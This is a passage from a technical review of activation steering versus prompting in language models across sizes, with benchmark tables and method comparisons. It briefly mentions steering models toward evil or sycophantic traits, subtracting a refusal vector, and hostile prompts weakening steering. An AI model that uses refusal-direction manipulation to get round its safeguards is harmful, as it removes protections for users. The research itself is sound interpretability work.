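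Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how easily such contradictions can arise. They used difference-in-means vectors to steer models towards concepts such as Paris, gave the models a neutral prompt, and measured how far the vector shifted next-word probability from a control, such as Tokyo, towards Paris. Their main comparison uses five base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

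With the same raw multiplier and relative depth in every model, the effect grew steadily with size. Anyone who stopped there could have announced that larger models are easier to steer. Wu, Zhao and Chen then set the strength in proportion to the typical length of each model's residual stream, and counted a concept as steerable only if its vector worked, the control's vector had the opposite effect and random vectors did nothing. With a layer and strength fixed by hand, the larger models now looked harder to steer. Finally, they let each model have its own layer and strength, which they chose on some concepts and tested on others. This produced no clear trend in either direction:

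| Share of concepts that passed | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and strength fixed by hand | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Layer and strength chosen for each model | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The second row uses a larger set of 24 concepts, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with those in the first row. The relevant contrast is between the rows' overall patterns. Wu, Zhao and Chen argue that a study without comparable steering strengths can show a spurious rise or decline, and in making this argument they mention the decline that Ali and colleagues reported.

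They also estimated the trend from the size of the effect instead of the pass rate. The log-probability gap between target and control rose by 0.31 for each doubling in model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73, which extends further above zero than below it. The estimate is fragile. A version with three prompts per concept instead of six gave the same slope but an interval from −2.87 to +4.05, which is compatible with either a large rise or a large fall.

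Steering still had a clear effect in each of five larger models, which came from several families and had 24 to 72 billion parameters. This is good evidence that vectors don't stop working below 70 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence about the usable window, because a shift in the probability of the next word doesn't show whether the model could still write a sensible paragraph.

In at least one comparison, larger models were easier to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) includes a test on Pythia, a set of base models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data in the same order, which makes them unusually suitable for isolating the effect of size. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 out of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 out of 23 at 6.9 billion, and the average effect on the probability of the target word grew about 3.4 times. Both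 measures levelled off from 2.8 billion parameters.

The Pythia and OLMo results could both be true. Very small models may lack a clear internal direction for many concepts. Steering would then improve with size until models have learned those concepts, and anything that makes larger models harder to steer would show up only beyond that size. But the Pythia models are weaker than almost anything in use today and have had no instruction tuning, so the difference could have other causes.

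### Does the model family matter more than its size?

Most of these studies cover one or two model families. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Unlike the studies above, they tried to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector, rather than steer towards a trait or a topic.

A model is usually better at a task, such as naming a country's capital, when the prompt includes a few examples. Da Silva and colleagues record activations while the model processes such a prompt, then insert them in one of two ways when it processes a new question without examples. A function vector combines the average outputs of selected attention heads, which move information between tokens, and is added to the residual stream. A task vector is the residual stream recorded at one layer, and it replaces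 the one the model computes for the new question. If either vector has captured the task, the model should do about as well as it does with examples.

Even after a search over the layer, the strength and the number of attention heads, function vectors reached 90% of the accuracy of prompting with five examples in only 52% of the combinations of model and task, and task vectors did so in 35%. Steering worked well on most tasks in some models and on hardly any in others, even when the models were apparently similar. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and attention heads, widths, vocabulary sizes and other design features, but none of these explained the pattern. They suspect that training data may be responsible, but couldn't test this.

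Performance did not generally decline with model size. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models tested that had at least 13 billion parameters, and results varied less among these than among smaller models. But function vectors worked especially badly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

That last result contrasts with one from Wu, Zhao and Chen, who also tested Gemma 2 at this size, in its instruction-tuned version. On their measure, it was by far the most responsive of the five large models, with an effect of 22.9. The other four, from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families, scored between 4.5 and 7.1, although the largest had three times as many parameters as the smallest. Wu, Zhao and Chen searched only a coarse range of settings for these models and don't rank them, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, such a wide gap between Gemma and a Mistral model of similar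 size is hard to explain by the number of parameters. And if the same model can be among the worst for one method and the best for another, steerability may depend on the method as well as the model.

Part of the variation may come from small choices in how researchers make the steering vector. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) tested 512 concepts on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, taking activations from different tokens among the last few in the prompt. These tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Switching from one to another raised the success rate for fears, such as a fear of marriage, from about 10% to about 75%, but lowered it for moods from 99% to about 73%.

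These differences within a single model are larger than most of the differences between sizes described above. A researcher who uses one fixed recipe on a small and a large model can't tell whether the large one is harder to steer or the recipe suits it less well. The same doubt applies to differences between families. Still, families seem to vary enough that a decline across two or three sizes in one family, which is all that Llama 2 and OLMo provide, is weak evidence about large models in general.

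## The case that steering keeps pace when the method improves

Defenders of steering can accept the AxBench scores but blame them on the poor steering vectors of early 2025. In their view, the comparison between models with 2 and 9 billion parameters mostly showed how badly those vectors exploited the larger model. There is good evidence that better methods raise steering's score at a fixed model size. It is harder to establish whether that score then rises with model size as fast as prompting's does.

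### How poor were the early vectors?

A difference-in-means vector contains every average difference between two sets of examples. For example, if the answers that mention bridges are also more often about travel, the vector will push the model towards travel as well. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much harm this can do. They skewed the training examples for ten AxBench concepts so that about 90% came from one group of topics. The difference-in-means vector then pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector for that group (a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction), and its steering score fell from 0.57 to 0.31.

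Their remedy, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), needs no gradient descent. It starts from the average activation for the target concept minus the average over all the concepts in the data set. It then looks for directions along which examples of the target lie far from the overall average while examples of other concepts stay close to it. The steering vector keeps only the part of the difference that lies in those directions:

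v = P·(average for the target − average over all concepts)

Here P is the projection that discards everything else. With the skewed examples, CCS kept 88% of its score.

On AxBench concepts in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, steering scored 0.48 with an ordinary difference-in-means vector and 0.84 with CCS, while prompting scored 1.03. The cleaner averages in CCS thus raised steering from less than half of prompting's score to about four fifths. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, CCS scored 0.78 and prompting 0.97. Prompting still scored higher than steering in all three models that Xenos and colleagues tested. Those models have 8 or 9 billion parameters each, so the results can't show a trend with size.

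SAE features also did badly on AxBench partly because of how researchers chose them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels from Neuronpedia with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept the features that best matched a tag. For several of the sites, these features steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which had scored roughly three times as high as the original SAE features. But some of the gain came from easier targets, since a tag such as "baseball" is simpler than many Neuronpedia labels. Prompting's score also rose, and it remained higher than the score for steering.

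### Training a vector on pairs of answers

ReFT-r1 learns a steering vector by making sample answers more probable. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspected that this objective is a poor fit for instruction-tuned models, because developers also train those models on preferences between answers. In May 2025 they proposed reference-free preference steering (RePS), which trains the vector to make one answer more probable than another.

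Each concept has 72 training pairs. A pair consists of a question with two answers, one that works in the concept and one ordinary answer. For each pair, the method picks a steering strength at random from a preset list, adds the vector at that strength and calculates how strongly the steered model prefers the answer with the concept:

A = b·(log-probability per token of the concept answer) − (log-probability per token of the ordinary answer)

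It then runs the same pair with the vector's direction projected out of the activations:

h' = h − [max(0, h·v) / |v|²]·v

This deletes whatever part of h points along v. Without that part, the model should prefer the ordinary answer, so the second score reverses the preference:

B = c·(log-probability per token of the ordinary answer) − (log-probability per token of the concept answer)

Gradient descent adjusts v to reduce the sum of the two losses:

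loss = −log σ(A) − log σ(B)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as A and B rise. The weights b and c are never below 1. The weight b grows when the unsteered model gives the concept answer, such as a risotto recipe that mentions a bridge, a much lower probability than the ordinary one. Using random strengths during training prepares the vector for the later search over strengths, and Wu, Yu and colleagues found that it also made training much more stable.

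An earlier preference method, BiPO, scored only about 0.2 on both Gemma 2 models. It rewards the steered model for staying close to the unsteered one. Wu, Yu and colleagues think this is the wrong constraint when the aim is an answer the unsteered model would rarely give.

These are the steering scores at the middle layers. The method in the "ordinary training" row uses the same kind of vector, tuning budget and random strengths, but trains the vector only to make the sample answers more probable, roughly as ReFT-r1 does.

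| | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | Gemma 2 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 3 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Ordinary training | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Prompting − RePS | −0.058 | 0.183 | 0.256 | 0.278 |
| RePS ÷ prompting | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

RePS improves with each increase in model size, so steering methods do not all get worse over this range. Whether RePS keeps pace with prompting depends on the measure. The absolute gap between them widens with each increase, but the ratio of RePS's score to prompting's drops only between 2 and 9 billion parameters and then hardly changes.

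That flat ratio is the best evidence that steering keeps pace, but much of it depends on the step from 9 to 12 billion parameters, where almost everything about the test changed. The model switched to Gemma 3, and the maximum answer length rose from 128 to 768 tokens, which leaves far more room to work in a concept. The concept set shrank from 500 to 100, and the tuning budget for each steering method rose from 72 runs to 168. Prompting and RePS both scored 38% higher after this step, which could be due to the larger model or to an easier test.

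The remaining comparisons are better controlled. Between 2 and 9 billion parameters, the model family, answer length and tuning budget stayed the same, and steering went from slightly ahead of prompting to clearly behind. Between 12 and 27 billion, the whole test stayed the same, and prompting gained 0.061 while RePS gained 0.039. Repeated runs of one setup differed by up to 0.05, so this shows little change in the gap in either direction. The only well-controlled comparison with a large change therefore favours prompting, although RePS reduced the gap at 9 billion parameters to less than half its size with ReFT-r1.

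The preference loss accounts for only part of the improvement. At 9 billion parameters, ordinary training scored 0.788, well above ReFT-r1's 0.630, and the preference loss added another 0.104. In the two Gemma 3 models it added just 0.011 and 0.041, which could be noise. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that their extensive tuning on the larger models helped every method. If so, many of the early vectors performed poorly more because of careless training than because of the wrong objective. But steering needs this tuning for each new model and prompting doesn't, a difference the scores don't include.

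LoReFT, a more flexible edit to the activations, scored 0.757 at 9 billion parameters, 0.651 at 12 billion and 0.436 at 27 billion when trained with the RePS loss. With ordinary training, it scored only 0.129 in the largest model. Wu, Yu and colleagues hadn't tuned it properly there, because they judged that decent results would take an impractical number of runs. The low score is therefore poor evidence that flexible edits can't work well in large models, but it does suggest that a method that works well in small models can need too much tuning to be practical in large ones.

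### Letting a copy of the model write the vector

RePS has to train a separate vector for each concept. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network, the controller, to generate the vectors. The controller is a copy of the steered model with its last few layers removed. It takes a text description of the concept, and extra attention modules let it use the steered model's activations for the user's question. A small added network calculates a steering vector from the controller's final activation, and this vector goes into layer 20 of the steered model at every token. Training changes the controller's weights but not the steered model's.

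Sun and colleagues trained the controller on about 16,000 concepts from AxBench, with 72 questions for each. They then tested it on new questions, both for concepts from the training set and for concepts it had never encountered:

| | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen concepts: prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| Unseen concepts: HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| Unseen concepts: HyperSteer without the question | 0.373 | 0.633 |
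| Seen concepts: prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Seen concepts: HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |

Unseen concepts are the fairer test, since prompting gets no training on any concept. On unseen concepts, the gap between prompting and HyperSteer stayed almost the same, at 0.154 and 0.157, while HyperSteer's score rose from 80% to 86% of prompting's. On seen concepts, HyperSteer slightly outperformed prompting, by 1.5% in both models. These figures look better for steering than the RePS results at the same two model sizes.

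But the controller also grew with the steered model. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, it had almost as many parameters as the model it steered. For the 9-billion-parameter version, it kept 34 of the model's 42 layers. A larger controller may interpret a concept's description better and produce a better vector, even if the larger steered model is no more responsive to vectors than the smaller one. The improvement with size might therefore come from better interpretation of written requests, which is also the usual explanation for why prompting improves.

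A small experiment on the 2-billion-parameter model gives this some support. On ten concepts, after one pass through the training data, a two-layer controller scored 0.549 on unseen concepts and a 20-layer one scored 0.623. Starting from the model's own weights instead of random ones raised the score from 0.582 to 0.623. The controller's depth and what it has learned about language both seem to help, though ten concepts is a small sample. Using a 2-billion-parameter controller to steer the 9-billion-parameter model would separate the two effects, but Sun and colleagues didn't try this.

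The choice of layer is another, simpler reason to distrust the rise from 80% to 86%. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% of the way through the larger one. In the smaller model, RePS scored 0.15 lower at layer 20 than at layer 10, so HyperSteer was probably at a disadvantage there for reasons unrelated to size.

HyperSteer answers one practical objection to trained vectors, the computation needed to train each one. Its score on unseen concepts rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training concepts, while the computation needed per concept fell. In a fit by Sun and colleagues, the computation per concept needed to match ReFT-r1's loss approaches about an eighth of what ReFT-r1 uses to train a single vector. Someone who wants thousands of vectors could save a lot of computation, but someone who wants only one would do better to train it directly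 or write a prompt.

### Copying what a prompt does to each token

A prompt changes the activations unevenly from token to token, and Heyman and Vandeputte found the strongest changes at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards the target behaviour or away from it. In May 2026 they proposed Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), which replaces the constant strength with one that depends on the activation itself:

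h' = h + a·max(0, h·u + k)·v

The vector u and the number k are new, and they determine how much of v each token receives. If h·u + k is zero or less, the token receives none of v.

Heyman and Vandeputte train these values on answers that show the target behaviour. For personality traits, the model itself writes the answers under a steering prompt, and they keep only those that a judge rates as coherent and successful. They record the activations for each answer with the prompt present, then remove the prompt and adjust u, k and v so that steering reproduces those activations as closely as possible. In the strongest version, every layer has its own u, k and v, all trained together.

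They also trained versions that only make the sample answers more probable, and versions with a constant strength, which makes it possible to see which change matters. These are their AxBench scores:

| Layers steered | Strength | Trained to | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Constant | Produce the answers | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| One | Constant | Copy the prompt | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| One | Varies by token | Produce the answers | 0.618 | 0.667 |
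| One | Varies by token | Copy the prompt | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| All | Constant | Produce the answers | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| All | Constant | Copy the prompt | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| All | Varies by token | Produce the answers | 0.690 | 0.827 |
| All | Varies by token | Copy the prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | | | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The best version of PSR beats prompting in both models. At 2 billion parameters, one tradeoff is that its answers are noticeably less relevant to the question.

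The training target makes the largest difference as the model grows. Every version that copies the prompt improves by at least 0.249 between the two sizes, while no version trained on the answers improves by more than 0.137. This fits the suspicion that sample answers from another model hold the larger Gemma back. When the target comes from the larger model's own activations under a prompt, that limit disappears. (For the one-layer versions, some of the improvement probably comes from the position of layer 20 again. The all-layer versions don't have this problem.)

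Varying the steering strength across tokens matters less on AxBench than the idea behind PSR might suggest. At one layer of the larger model it gave no benefit, scoring 0.900 against 0.903 for a constant vector. Later layers may partly compensate for a constant strength. In Llama 3.2 3B, Heyman and Vandeputte found that a constant vector made the steered layer's activations less similar to prompted ones than no steering did, but that the similarity increased in later layers. They infer that the model can redistribute the effect of a constant vector to more suitable tokens.

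Even so, the best PSR version's lead over prompting shrank from 0.140 to 0.045 as the model grew, because prompting gained 0.344 and PSR gained 0.249. The PSR results are strong evidence that steering can match prompting in a 9-billion-parameter model, but weaker evidence that it will in a much larger one.

Its results on other tests vary by model. The trait scores below are averages over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with PSR's strength set so that its answers are as coherent as prompted ones. The format scores are the percentage of instructions followed, such as a request for a certain layout. For PSR, they use the version trained on the answers, which usually did better on the format tests.

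| Test | Model | Prompting | PSR, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| Traits | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| Traits | Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.6 | 83.9 |
| Format | Phi-3 mini | 72.5 | 69.0 |
| Format | Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| Format | Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 68.7 |
| Format | Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 71.9 |

The two Llama models score too close to the maximum to show much about size, but the two Gemma models allow a more informative comparison within a single model family. On format instructions, PSR, one of the best steering methods available, scored slightly higher than prompting in the smaller Gemma model but almost 14 points lower in the larger one. From the smaller model to the larger, prompting gained 18.9 points and PSR gained only 3.2.

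Steering is at an unfair disadvantage on five of these instruction types because they include a detail such as the number of sections. A vector trained for "several sections" cannot represent whether the user wants two or three. When those types are excluded, PSR beat prompting in three of the four models. But users often make such requests, and a prompt handles them without special preparation.

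### Steering only the start of an answer

A prompt also differs from most steering in when it acts. It stands at the beginning of the text, and the model refers back to it through attention. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked whether a vector could have the same effect on attention as a prompt. When the model processes a token, an attention head gives every available token j a weight w_j and takes a weighted average of what those tokens offer, their values u_j:

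output = Σ w_j·u_j / Σ w_j

An extra prompt token p adds w_p·u_p to the top of this fraction and w_p to the bottom. Steering has the same effect if it changes an existing token n's weight to w_n + w_p and its value to the average of u_n and u_p, weighted by w_n and w_p. Zhu and Zhu prove that some steering vector does both, as long as some change to the activation alters the token's weight but not its value.

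The proof covers one layer at a time and holds the surrounding activations fixed, so it doesn't show that a vector can replace a prompt in a whole model. The match is also exact for only some of the later tokens that use the result, and the error grows for tokens whose activations differ more. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, longer prompts were generally harder to match. This may be one reason steering works better for broad requests than for detailed ones, though the experiment measured attention outputs, not the quality of answers.

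Zhu and Zhu then tried a simple method they call prefix steering. It uses existing steering directions, which they estimate by difference in means, but adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. They tested it on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks covered refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem.

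Short steering often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the answer and reduced accuracy less. On the formatting tasks, its effect lasted through a stretch of reasoning to the final answer, long after the steering had ended. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box, while steering had more control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers, so a request for plain text has to overcome that tendency.

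Some of the large accuracy losses that Sprejer and colleagues found with Auto Steer may come from steering for too long, and prefix steering might avoid them because it stops after a few tokens. It also leaves the model to write nearly all of the answer by itself, which a larger model should do better. Steering would then benefit from size much as prompting does. Zhu and Zhu show that brief steering can work in models with up to 32 billion parameters, but they discuss their results by task and not by size, so they don't show that it works better in the larger ones.

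### What steering may lose by copying prompts

Someone who favours prompting could argue that if PSR catches up by copying prompts, it improves with size because prompting does, and it may lose whatever made steering worth having as a separate method. The AxBench scores partly support this. With constant vectors at every layer, the score fell from 0.792 to 0.757 as the model grew when the vectors were trained on sample answers, but rose from 0.783 to 1.053 when they were trained to copy the prompt. Most of the benefit of size seems to reach the vector through the prompt. HyperSteer also depends on a network that interprets a written description. On the trait tests, PSR can't learn a behaviour that no prompt produces, because the training data exclude prompts that fail.

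A vector can recover most of prompting's score without copying a prompt, however. RePS and CCS use no activations from a prompted model, yet with a single direction at one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they reached 83% and 82% of prompting's score, close to the 84% reached by the constant vector that copies a prompt. The CCS figure comes from a different judge and fewer concepts, so the close agreement is partly luck. The methods that match prompting may do better than these three because they are more flexible, since HyperSteer generates a new vector for each question and the best PSR version steers every layer.

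Copied vectors also remain useful alongside a prompt. On the format instructions, prompting alone scored 85.7 in the larger Gemma 2. Adding the all-layer PSR that copies prompts raised the score to 92.4 and made answers only slightly less coherent. In the smaller model, the same combination raised the score from 66.8 to 81.3. The vector may only strengthen the prompt's effect, so these gains don't prove that it contributes anything new.

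The results for CCS outside AxBench suggest that a vector made without any prompt can do better than prompting on some tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into false answers, CCS scored 80.3 in Llama 3.1 and 92.2 in Gemma 2, compared with 58.7 and 71.9 for prompting. It also led on personality traits and emotions in all three models. But Xenos and colleagues tuned CCS separately for each concept and used only a short instruction as the prompt. In Gemma 2, the TruthfulQA prompt did worse than no prompt at all (79.5), so a better prompt might have closed much of the gap.

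Another test used 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 at 8 billion parameters. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the target concept fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 93% to 80% with CCS. With an ordinary difference-in-means vector, it fell from 36% to 10%, so lasting longer than a prompt is a strength of CCS and not of steering in general. The test covered only five concepts.

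Resistance to the user's text is probably the property most at risk. RePS vectors can withstand users' attempts to talk the model out of its instructions, and a fixed vector has an advantage there because nothing the user writes can change it. HyperSteer computes its vector partly from the user's question, and PSR sets its strength from activations that the question affects, so a hostile message might weaken the steering in either method. Sun et al. and Heyman and Vandeputte both mention attacks through the prompt as a weakness of prompting, but neither paper's benchmarks include such attacks, so it is unknown whether the methods that come closest to prompting's performance share this weakness.

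## Layer and strength: are large models steered in the wrong place or too weakly?

Steering scores depend on the layer where researchers add the vector and how strongly they apply it. If they choose these settings less well for larger models, steering will appear to weaken with size even if larger models respond to it just as well as smaller ones. Layer choice has a large effect on the AxBench scores and can reverse the apparent trend with size. It can't explain the decline in Llama 2, however, because Ali and colleagues tried every layer of all three models. Strength is the more likely problem there, since the same multiplier can be a weaker intervention in one model than in another.

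### How the choice of layer changes the trend

AxBench steers each Gemma 2 model at a middle layer and a late one. Wu, Yu and colleagues used the same layers to test RePS, their trained vector. Moving to the late layer lowers the steering score in both models, and lowers it more in the larger one:

| | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | Change | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
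| Relative depth | 0.38 | 0.77 | | 0.48 | 0.74 | |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | −20% | 0.892 | 0.624 | −30% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | −20% | 0.630 | 0.401 | −36% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | −40% | 0.322 | 0.158 | −51% |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | +3% | 0.777 | 0.764 | −2% |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | +5% | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0% |

Each layer has its own list of concepts, but harder concepts on the late lists are unlikely to have contributed to these losses. In the last two rows, the scores for prompting and for LoReFT, which edits the same four layers for every list, change by no more than 5% between lists.

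The choice of training settings may account for part of the loss with RePS. Wu, Yu and colleagues searched for good settings at layers 7 to 10 of the smaller model and 16 to 24 of the larger, then reused them at the late layers. But difference-in-means vectors need no such training, and they lose even more.

The trend with size therefore depends on which layers we compare:

| Layers compared (2B and 9B) | RePS | ReFT-r1 |
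|---|---|---|
| Same number: 20 and 20 | +47% | +24% |
| Middle: 10 and 20 | +18% | 0% |
| Late: 20 and 31 | +3% | −21% |

ReFT-r1's four scores could support a claim that steering improves with size, stays level or gets worse, depending on which layers are compared. The first row is the least fair comparison, because it sets a late layer of the smaller model against a middle layer of the larger one. The late layers are the closest match in relative depth, but nobody who had searched for a good layer would choose them. For someone who wants steering to work, the middle layers matter most, and the larger model does at least as well there. The late layers mainly show that a poor choice of layer hurts steering more in the larger model.

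### Where the best layer lies

Ali and colleagues found the peak effect on refusal at about 0.4 of the way through Llama 2. That is around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and layer 32 in the 70-billion-parameter one, so a researcher who reused layer 13 in the largest model would be steering it at a relative depth of only 0.16. Other searches mostly agree with the figure of 0.4. The table below combines results from Panickssery and colleagues, from Hao and colleagues and from Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, all of whom used CAA:

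| Model | Number of layers | Best layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.34–0.41 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 40 | 14–15 | 0.35–0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 29 | 0.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.41–0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.61–0.68 |

Qwen2.5 is the exception. Applying Llama's figure of 0.4 to it would mean steering at layer 11, six layers before the earliest that Raj selected for any of seven behaviours. Not all Qwen models seem to share this exception. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found the strongest response in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 at layers 22 to 25 of 64. They also found a larger steering effect at 9 and 27 billion parameters than at 4 billion.

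Relative depth is therefore a good place to start a search for the best layer, but it can't replace the search. Ali and colleagues also report that the best layers for adding and subtracting the refusal vector were two apart in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one apart in the 13-billion-parameter model, and the same in the largest. This pattern might affect how fine the search needs to be. They suggest that models with more layers may separate features more finely across them, so researchers could steer more precisely by matching each feature to its layer.

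If so, one search would find the best layer for both directions in a deep model, but a coarse search might miss it. A researcher who tried every eighth layer of an 80-layer model could skip the peak and wrongly conclude that the model is hard to steer. But gaps of 2, 1 and 0 layers could easily be noise, and two peaks in the same place can both be broad. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) found that in two 8-billion-parameter models, neighbouring layers in the middle of the network have such similar steering vectors that the layers are nearly interchangeable. A coarse search would be unlikely to miss a peak that broad. Nobody seems to have measured how the width of the peak changes with model size.

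The Gemma 3 results are less certain than those for Llama 2, because Wu, Yu and colleagues didn't try every layer. Their published search covers seven layers, from 14 to 38, in both the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, and they judged the settings on only three concepts. They report large differences between layers. They steered the smaller model at layer 22 of 48 and the larger at layer 24 of 62, although layer 24 isn't among the seven. These relative depths, 0.46 and 0.39, are close to where steering works best in Llama models. A badly misplaced vector therefore probably doesn't explain why RePS gained so little between those two sizes, but a better layer might still raise its score.

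### How deep models use their later layers

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) offers a possible reason why a late layer would be a poor place to steer, although it didn't study steering. It compared the length of each layer's output with the length of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network and dropped sharply near the middle. Apart from the last few layers, the second half changed the stream much less.

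Csordás and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time while the model processed the earlier part of a text, then checked how this affected its computation on later tokens. Skipping a layer had a large effect in the first half of the model but hardly any in the second half, although the second-half layers did matter for predicting the next token. The researchers conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction. A vector added there could still make the word "bridge" more likely, but it would come too late to influence most of the computation that later tokens build on. This would fit the low scores at AxBench's late layers.

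In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of a deeper Qwen model from that of a shallower one, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. They infer that the deeper model performs much the same computation in smaller steps, which is the best justification for comparing models by relative depth. Smaller steps also make it less likely that a steering vector loses its effect in a deep model just because more layers follow it.

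### Steering several layers at once

Another way to influence a deep model is to add vectors at several layers. Nelwan and Wicaksono tested this in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, both with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions about six traits. They added a CAA vector at full strength in each chosen layer. In one condition they steered the same layers for every question, choosing those with the largest average effect. In the other they chose the layers separately for each question, using the target answer to find the best ones. Averaged over the six traits, Llama 3 gave these probabilities to the target answer:

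| Layers steered | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same layers for every question | 77.6% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 81.9% |
| Best layers for each question | 77.6% | 87.5% | 92.8% | 95% |

With the same layers throughout, steering a second layer adds little and steering a third makes the result worse. The middle layers have similar vectors, so steering several of them is much like steering one of them harder, and the total strength can exceed the usable range. Severe damage to the fluency of the models' written explanations also increased with the number of layers. Nearly all of it occurred for one trait in Llama 3, where Nelwan and Wicaksono counted 30 cases with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five.

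The second row shows that steering more layers can help when the layers suit the question. Choosing them requires the correct answer, which isn't available in normal use, but Nelwan and Wicaksono also trained a small network to choose layers from the prompt alone. On questions where the model had room to improve, this network achieved 93% of the best possible improvement in Llama 3 and 65% in Aya Expanse. Results from a single average layer may therefore understate how well a model can be steered, though we can't tell from two models of the same size whether this effect is greater in larger models.

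Another way to avoid the problem is to train the vectors together, as Heyman and Vandeputte did when they steered every layer. Joint training adjusts each vector to the effects of the others, whereas the effects of separately computed CAA vectors accumulate.

### When the same strength is a weaker push

Strength is harder to compare across models than layer, because a multiplier has no fixed meaning. What probably matters is how large the added vector is next to the residual stream it joins. Raj measures this as a ratio, the relative perturbation size:

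relative perturbation size = |a| · (length of v) / (typical length of h)

Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector of length 8 to each of two models at a strength of 1. If the residual stream has a typical length of 80 in the smaller model and 200 in the larger, the vector is 10% of the stream's length in the smaller model and 4% in the larger. The larger model's behaviour may change less simply because the vector is smaller relative to the stream. To reach 10% in the larger model, the researcher would have to raise the strength to 2.5.

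*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a reason to expect a longer stream in a deeper model. If each layer's output has a length of 1 and the outputs point in unrelated directions, the stream after n layers has a length of about √n. At a relative depth of 0.4, that length is 3.6 in a 32-layer model and 5.7 in an 80-layer one. A vector 10% as long as the first stream would be only 6.3% as long as the second.

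Real models don't follow this rule closely. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, over the layers it analyses, the stream grows 1.5 times longer in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, 4.3 times in the smallest GPT-2 and 4.4 times in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports a much larger increase for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, from about 9 to 942. It places the value of 942 at layer 31 of a model with 16 layers, so it may count the two halves of each layer separately. The studies cover different ranges of layers, and none of these figures shows how the length changes with size within a family. But they show that a strength tuned for one family, or one depth, is a poor guide to the right strength for another.

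The first token can distort a measurement of the residual stream's typical length. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the first token's stream at layer 7 is 11 times the usual length. In a 20-token prompt, one such value would raise the average by half, and a researcher who scaled the steering vector to that average would steer the other tokens more strongly than intended. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this.

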